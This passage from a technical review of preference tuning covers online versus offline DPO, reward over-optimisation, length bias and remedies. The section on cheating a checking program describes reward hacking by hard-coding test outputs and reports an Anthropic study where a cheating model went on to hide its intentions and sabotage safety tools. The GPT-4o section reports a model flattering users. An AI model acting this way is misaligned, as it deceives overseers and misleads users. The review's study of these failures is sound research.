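Online DPO could also fail in maths, where answers sometimes became extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference model along with the copy reduced this risk. Adding an SFT term, which had helped Pang and colleagues' iterative DPO, brought no benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the preferred answers' log-probabilities hardly fell in their runs, so there was little likelihood displacement to correct.

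### Why fresh answers help

The comparison between offline and online DPO isolates the effect of using fresh answers generated during training well, because both methods used the same loss and scorer, and the offline answers came from the model that training started from. In maths, a program supplied the rewards, so a reward model that generalises well can't explain the gap between the two methods.

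Training on answers sampled from a recent policy helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards for length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model seldom wrote, PPO learned faster and ended with better answers if it used recent samples. When the reward favoured answers of ordinary length, the age of the samples made little difference. Online training may therefore help less with a small change in tone than with a new skill.

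A wider variety of answers alone explains little of online training's advantage over offline training on three of the four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Tang, Guo and colleagues saved every pair from an online run with the IPO loss. Training a new policy on those pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than with ordinary offline training on those three datasets, but it nearly caught up with the online policy on the fourth, Chatbot Arena. A pair seems most useful when the policy is currently likely to write answers like those in it. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits with the success of semi-online DPO.

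Better answers in the fixed dataset didn't close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues took both answers in each pair from a policy that had finished online training, but offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. This is consistent with Ivison and colleagues' work, where data had a large effect but the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers.

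Lowering the probability of bad answers also helps. It explains why PPO and DPO beat methods that only imitate good answers, but not why PPO beats DPO, since both do it. In their simplest test, Tajwar and colleagues took a method that imitates the best of several answers and added a term that lowers the probability of bad ones. This change closed most of the gap with IPO. Combining negative examples with fresh answers helped more than either alone, and online DPO did better than offline DPO or PPO on the length tasks where good answers were rare.

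The separate reward model is the most disputed cause. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model judged newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. To improve offline training, their method DP3O uses both the record of which answer won and a reward model's estimate of the chance of winning. If that estimate is 70%, a loss with this target is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by 0.85, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

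DP3O generated no new answers during training, yet it performed about as well as iterative DPO and took roughly 42% less training time. This is good evidence that a separate reward model contributes to the gap. But DP3O can train its reward model from a different language model, which may bring in knowledge that the policy lacks.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest why training a reward model first could help even when it adds no information. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one, so a limited set of preference pairs may be enough to learn a good scorer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that this simple scorer rates highly, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly from the pairs.

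A policy that is better at predicting which of two answers is preferred does not always generate better answers. When Tang and colleagues tested their policies on fixed pairs of answers, the offline policies identified the better answer 60–70% of the time and the online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies generated better answers.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained models on the same prompts with GRPO and with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. One round of fine-tuning did not improve accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token, even with the best of nine configurations. GRPO raised the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. It mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. GRPO had the advantage of fresh answers and negative examples,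 so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The advantage of online training can be limited to some tests. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K problems. A version of GRPO reached 58.0% on the GSM8K test, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO. On the harder MATH test, GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Li presents the GSM8K result as partial evidence against Wu and colleagues' argument that GRPO and DPO are closely related. But Li's DPO used fixed pairs of answers, so the difference could come entirely from the source of the training answers.

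PPO and GRPO perform about equally well when trained with the same reward. *AgentArk* (2026) trained models with both, using the same reward model to score individual reasoning steps, and their accuracies differed by less than 0.7 points in all eight comparisons. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles reached a final reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. GRPO's lower compute requirements are therefore a good reason to choose it over PPO.

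Online training depends on a scorer that remains reliable as the policy changes. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with the same reward model. The offline policy improved by about 0.6 points, while the online one stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weighted form of DPO also worked better offline when a weak language model supplied the labels. The offline answers resembled those the weak model had trained on, so it could judge them more accurately.

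Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* describes DOTA, which generates fresh answers only for selected prompts because generating them takes a lot of computation. DOTA uses only the current policy's probabilities to estimate which prompts have pairs that would change the policy most, and favours those prompts. Selecting pairs by the gap in their reward scores requires generating all the answers first, and can waste training on preferences the policy has already learned. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut computation to about a third without making training less effective.

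### The case for offline DPO

Offline DPO is often still a sensible choice, because a developer can try many datasets with the compute that one online run takes. Li's GRPO run at 1.5 billion parameters took about six times as long as SFT. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the dataset had a much larger effect than the algorithm, so trying different datasets with DPO may improve a model more than switching to PPO.

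Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, considers ease of experimentation DPO's most important contribution. He thinks online methods may ultimately perform better, but recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on AI-labelled pairs.

The savings are greatest when each answer takes a long time to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent that researches questions over many steps. To avoid running the agent throughout training, its developers generated several attempts at each task beforehand. They paired the two best with the two worst and trained with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs.

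Offline training also has fewer parts that can fail. When Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to a PPO run on Llama 3 8B, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, although the labelled data had not changed. But Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and reduced the problem by increasing a small constant in the optimiser.

### Model sizes, judges and tuning

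Most of these experiments used small models. Tang and colleagues' main policies had 770 million parameters, Lanchantin and colleagues' had 8 billion, and Xu and colleagues' largest had 34 billion. Tang and colleagues still found a gap with larger policies, but only over a limited range of sizes. Li ran reinforcement learning only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the ranking of the offline methods reversed between 3 and 7 billion. The size of the gap in today's largest models is unknown.

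Several of the cleanest experiments replaced people with a "gold" model. Tang and colleagues used one model both to label the pairs and to judge the final answers. This gives the experiment a known standard, but a model can probably learn another model's preferences more easily than those of many people who disagree. In chat, judges may also favor longer answers, and the answers in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs generally became longer during training.

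Automatic checks can also mislead, because they may mark a correct answer wrong for its format. Before training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the checker accepted any answer format and 10.7% when it required a specific one. Some of the differences between methods on this test therefore reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

Unequal tuning can favour either method. Xu and colleagues made three improvements to PPO, without which it would have lost to SFT on APPS. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline method but not the online one, which makes the online method's win more convincing. Li used the same learning rate for every method and DPO's usual β of 0.1, which may have understated DPO's performance. Li also found that a default in the data-loading software had made supposedly independent runs almost identical. After the fix, two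 DPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a larger difference than many of the reported gaps between methods.

Methods trained on the same labels can use different amounts of computation. *DDO-RM* (2026) argues that a fair test of methods with a reward model should give each one the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers. Offline DPO can't meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues show what PPO can add when the labels stay the same, but a developer with a fixed budget could instead spend the money for PPO's extra computation on more or better labels for DPO.

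## Over-optimisation: when a higher reward means worse answers

Past some point in training, a policy's measured reward can keep rising while its answers get worse. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### Measuring the decline with a stand-in for people

Finding where the decline starts requires measuring the true quality of answers at many points in training, which would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.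 They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among n answers. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

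| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward gained | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

Here α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The curve peaks where its slope reaches zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

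Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the policy is back where it started when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.48 at d = 7.4. If a better reward model lowered β by a quarter, the best-of-n peak would rise by a third and the reinforcement learning peak would double. (These coefficients are invented. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which it occurs.)

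Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results well, which is good evidence that it holds beyond the data used to choose it.

The gold score can fall only if its relationship to the proxy's score changes as the policy moves away from the answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, a feature that accompanies good answers in the training data may stop doing so in more extreme answers. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy's, so more optimisation would still help.

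In one of the paper's examples, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was about tornadoes. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had fallen to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results on single questions are noisy, but the pothole's score is also a reminder that the gold model can't replace a human judge. The experiment measures how a small model's errors grow relative to a larger model, but doesn't measure the larger model's own errors.

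### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the peak was higher and came further from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

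Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Earlier researchers couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold reward a developer can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line.

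Under either formula, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If the peak were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%. The result has two limits. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.

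A KL divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, answers improved and then worsened at a much higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy's score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

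### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can also over-optimise, even without a separate reward model, because its implicit reward is learned from the same limited set of preference pairs. With PPO, a developer can stop training before the policy learns to exploit the reward model's worst errors. In DPO, the policy itself defines the implicit reward, so an error in an answer's reward is already an error in its probability.

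In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in three direct methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops widening the gap between a pair's implicit rewards once it reaches a fixed margin. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method, each giving a different KL budget. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

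Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods. Runs with wide KL budgets did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. They saw each pair only once, so memorising repeated examples can't be the cause. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant method, with little or no decline in the largest model. Correcting for length, the most common exploit, did not remove the problem.

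The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had a visible relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these training statistics can't tell whether a policy is still improving or past its peak.

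### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to too few constraints. Their 92,000 pairs impose at most 92,000 conditions on a policy that assigns a probability to every possible text. A policy can therefore minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an answer that nobody has labelled, as in the example from Xu and colleagues.

This shows that the loss permits bad policies, but not that training will produce them. To test this, the researchers trained a small network to choose among short sequences of actions, first on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results. A single pair is an extreme case, but the direction of the effect matches the likelihood displacement seen in full-sized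 models.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

A KL penalty should discourage such moves, but the penalty for them is small. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, its log-ratio is only 6.9. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, based on a reward estimate that may be wrong.

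*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. With the same rewards and β, this limits the increase to roughly 11 times. The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If z is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, DPO's implicit reward is β log z and χPO's is β(z + log z). When an answer's log-probability rises by 2, z is 7.4, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.94 instead of 0.2. The loss therefore becomes small after a much smaller rise in probability, which leaves less pressure on the policy to move further.

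In one example from the χPO paper, the reference model gives a familiar answer half the time, and that answer has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 5% each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining 40% goes to another answer with a reward of 0. The preference data contain neither of the rare answers, so the learner has to guess which is good, and it guesses wrong. With β = 0.1, DPO's formula gives the bad rare answer 94% of the probability, while χPO's gives it 26%. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 after DPO and 0.36 after χPO. Raising β would protect DPO from the mistake, but would also stop it from learning much from the good data.

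Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
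|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much more forgiving of bad settings. But the first row is the standard set-up for DPO, and there the difference is well within the margin of error. The same β also holds a χPO policy closer to the reference model, so the other rows partly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. χPO isn't immune either, since its win rate fell by more than eight points between two passes and four at β = 0.05. The main benefit in this experiment is protection against a poor choice of β or too much training, and the best policy is hardly better.

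### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation also affects widely used products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

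The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

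OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the other results were good. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, both the training signal and the test will favour a flattering model.

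This isn't a clean demonstration of the effect that Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no curve of true quality against reward. It fits better with a second problem, which they describe but leave out of their experiment, a mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. A larger reward model trained on the same ratings would have predicted them more accurately, including the ratings that favoured flattery.

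### Cheating a checking program

Flattery doesn't raise the score from a program that runs tests on code, which is one reason why many GRPO recipes drop the KL penalty. But the program checks only what its developers specified, so a model might, for example, write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that also covers the exploitation of learned reward models.

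Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, published in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic had used these environments in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat and, without being trained to, also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools.

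The hints made cheating much more likely, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking rather than how often it arises without them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, exploiting the reward led to worse answers, but here it also changed the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the tests.

Strict instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic's researchers had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as often as before, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misconduct. The technique limits the damage, but the developer still has to fix the flawed checker.

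### Which remedies work

Stopping early has the clearest measured effect. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO with β = 0.05 scored 18 points higher after one pass through the data than after four, and its best checkpoint came about halfway through the first pass. Neither the proxy's score nor the DPO loss shows where the peak is, so it is hard to know when to stop. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data would allow an increase of about 4.6. Their theory does not give the starting value for a real dataset, so developers still have to find it by testing.

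A stronger KL penalty did no better than stopping early in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Changing the form of the penalty or loss looks more promising, given the results for χPO and IPO. However, those results come from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

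Another remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. With the invented coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to 3.53. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. The labels also have to be new, since fresh answers scored by an unchanged reward model did not prevent exploitation in *CroCo*'s Danish experiment.

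An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and accepts a high score only if the models agree. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. This is expected, because reward models trained on the same pairs are likely to share some errors, and combining their scores cannot remove an error that all of them make.

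Developers can also correct a known fault directly, but the policy may then exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

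Developers can use a held-out judge, one that played no part in training, to find errors peculiar to the reward model, but only if it scores answers that the trained policy generates. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or lowered true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published attempts at correction they surveyed reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

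## Length bias: why tuned models write more

Language models usually write longer answers after preference tuning. Some of the extra text is useful, but some comes from length bias, a tendency of labels, rewards or losses to favour longer answers regardless of quality. The bias can enter through the labels, the reward model, the way DPO sums log-probabilities, and the way GRPO divides its loss among tokens.

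### Reward models that favour long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked answers to technical questions; and RLCD, where a language model wrote deliberately good and bad replies. They sorted answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards within each band. Any gain that disappears in this comparison came from longer answers.

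| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
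| Win rate over SFT, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, length accounted for nearly all of the gain. The 2% not due to length is a rough figure, because few answers from before and after PPO were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share not due to length was 15%. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

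Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with their lengths. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when the label favored the shorter one. Length is easier for a network to learn than quality, so a small preference for length in the labels can become a large one in the scores.

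For the last row of the table, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length. These policies did about as well as the ordinary ones. The judges were language models that may be biased toward long answers, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

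### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small change per token adds up to more in a longer answer. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers of a pair by 0.02. A preferred answer of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 2. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.4 to the margin between them, entirely because of the difference in length. If the rejected answer were the longer one, the same change would reduce the margin by 0.4. The sum can therefore magnify a preference for length that is already in the data, but it doesn't create one by itself.

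*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that a small length difference in the preference data can lead to much longer answers after DPO. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in HH-RLHF, and 38 and 35 in a dataset of Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as the preferred or rejected ones. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

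The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation on answers the policy wrote. Park and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploiting the reward's errors outside the training data, as it does with a separate reward model.

Part of that correlation, however, comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is positive once the policy differs from the reference model. Each additional token tends to add to the sum, so a longer answer will usually have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has not learned to prefer longer answers. The doubling in length is better evidence of bias than the correlation.

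Length may also explain why DPO often stops improving early. In one HH-RLHF run, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate had already peaked by then. With a penalty on length, the win rate kept rising for two passes. But Rafailov and colleagues found over-optimisation even after correcting for length, so length can only be part of the cause.

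*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compares the effects of DPO on length and formatting using MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements from 227 annotators, who favoured long answers and Markdown formatting about equally. DPO made a half-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer, but changed its use of Markdown by less than the variation between runs. DPO sums log-probabilities over all of an answer's tokens, which could explain why it affected length in particular. But SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens sampled from the two answers, made the model's answers 132 tokens longer, so the annotators' preference for length can evidently lengthen answers even without that sum.

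### How GRPO divides the loss

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. In a group with one correct answer out of four, every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token of a wrong answer gets −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Among correct answers, each token of a short answer gets a stronger push upwards than each token of a long one. The loss therefore favors shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong.

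DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the loss caused some of this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The paper's fix, Dr. GRPO, divides the summed token loss by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, so tokens in long and short wrong answers receive the same penalty.

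The paper compared the two losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems. Under both, answers got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO's other change affects how much weight each question gets, so it is less likely to explain the difference in length.

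PPO code had the same fault. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations the paper examined did, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The paper speculates that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with TRL, so this division may have contributed to the lengthening they observed.

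The division seems to matter more for length than for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones. The accuracy results followed the same pattern under Dr. GRPO's loss.

*DAPO* instead gives every token in the group equal weight, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten times the influence of one with 100. The paper's reasons are that, under the original loss, the policy learns too little from each step of a good long solution and receives too little penalty for gibberish and repetition, which are common in overlong answers. The new loss barely raised accuracy, but it made training more stable and kept length from growing out of control. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses this loss as its default.

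DAPO also deals with answers that hit the length limit. Trainers commonly give these answers a bad reward, which punishes sound reasoning for being unfinished. DAPO first tried leaving them out of the loss, then added a gradual penalty. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1. A correct answer that just fits within the limit therefore ends with 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer, so the penalty encourages the policy to be concise without encouraging it to give up on hard problems.

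That distinction matters because reasoning models often benefit from writing more. Extra steps let a model check a result or try another approach. In the Qwen experiment, length still rose along with the reward after Dr. GRPO removed the bias, and the Indian-language model got worse at AIME when training shortened its reasoning. More text doesn't always help, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers contained self-reflection more often than its base model's, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. *What Broke & Why* suggests that a gradual rise in length without a rise in accuracy is a warning sign.

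### Longer answers win more comparisons

Length also distorts AlpacaEval and similar tests, in which a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with an added request to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, beat its own standard answers in 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

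| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The length-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

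P(model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents general quality, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off, because a large difference matters little more than a moderate one. The corrected score is the win rate recalculated with the length term set to zero. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The win rate is then 55% before the correction and 40% after it.

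A developer could try to exploit the correction by truncating the model's bad answers, so that the regression attributes their losses to short length. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of the length term to prevent this.

The correction raised an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places, while the largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

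Length control treats the whole effect of length as bias. If a longer answer wins because it includes a step the user needed, the correction removes that credit too. The corrected score can also still be manipulated somewhat, since Claude 2.1 gained 12 points when asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Even so, the corrected score is a much safer way to compare preference-tuning methods, because a method can raise the original score just by making answers longer.

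### Correcting DPO for length

Park and colleagues add a length term to DPO's loss, a method usually called R-DPO:

loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) + α · (length of preferred − length of rejected))

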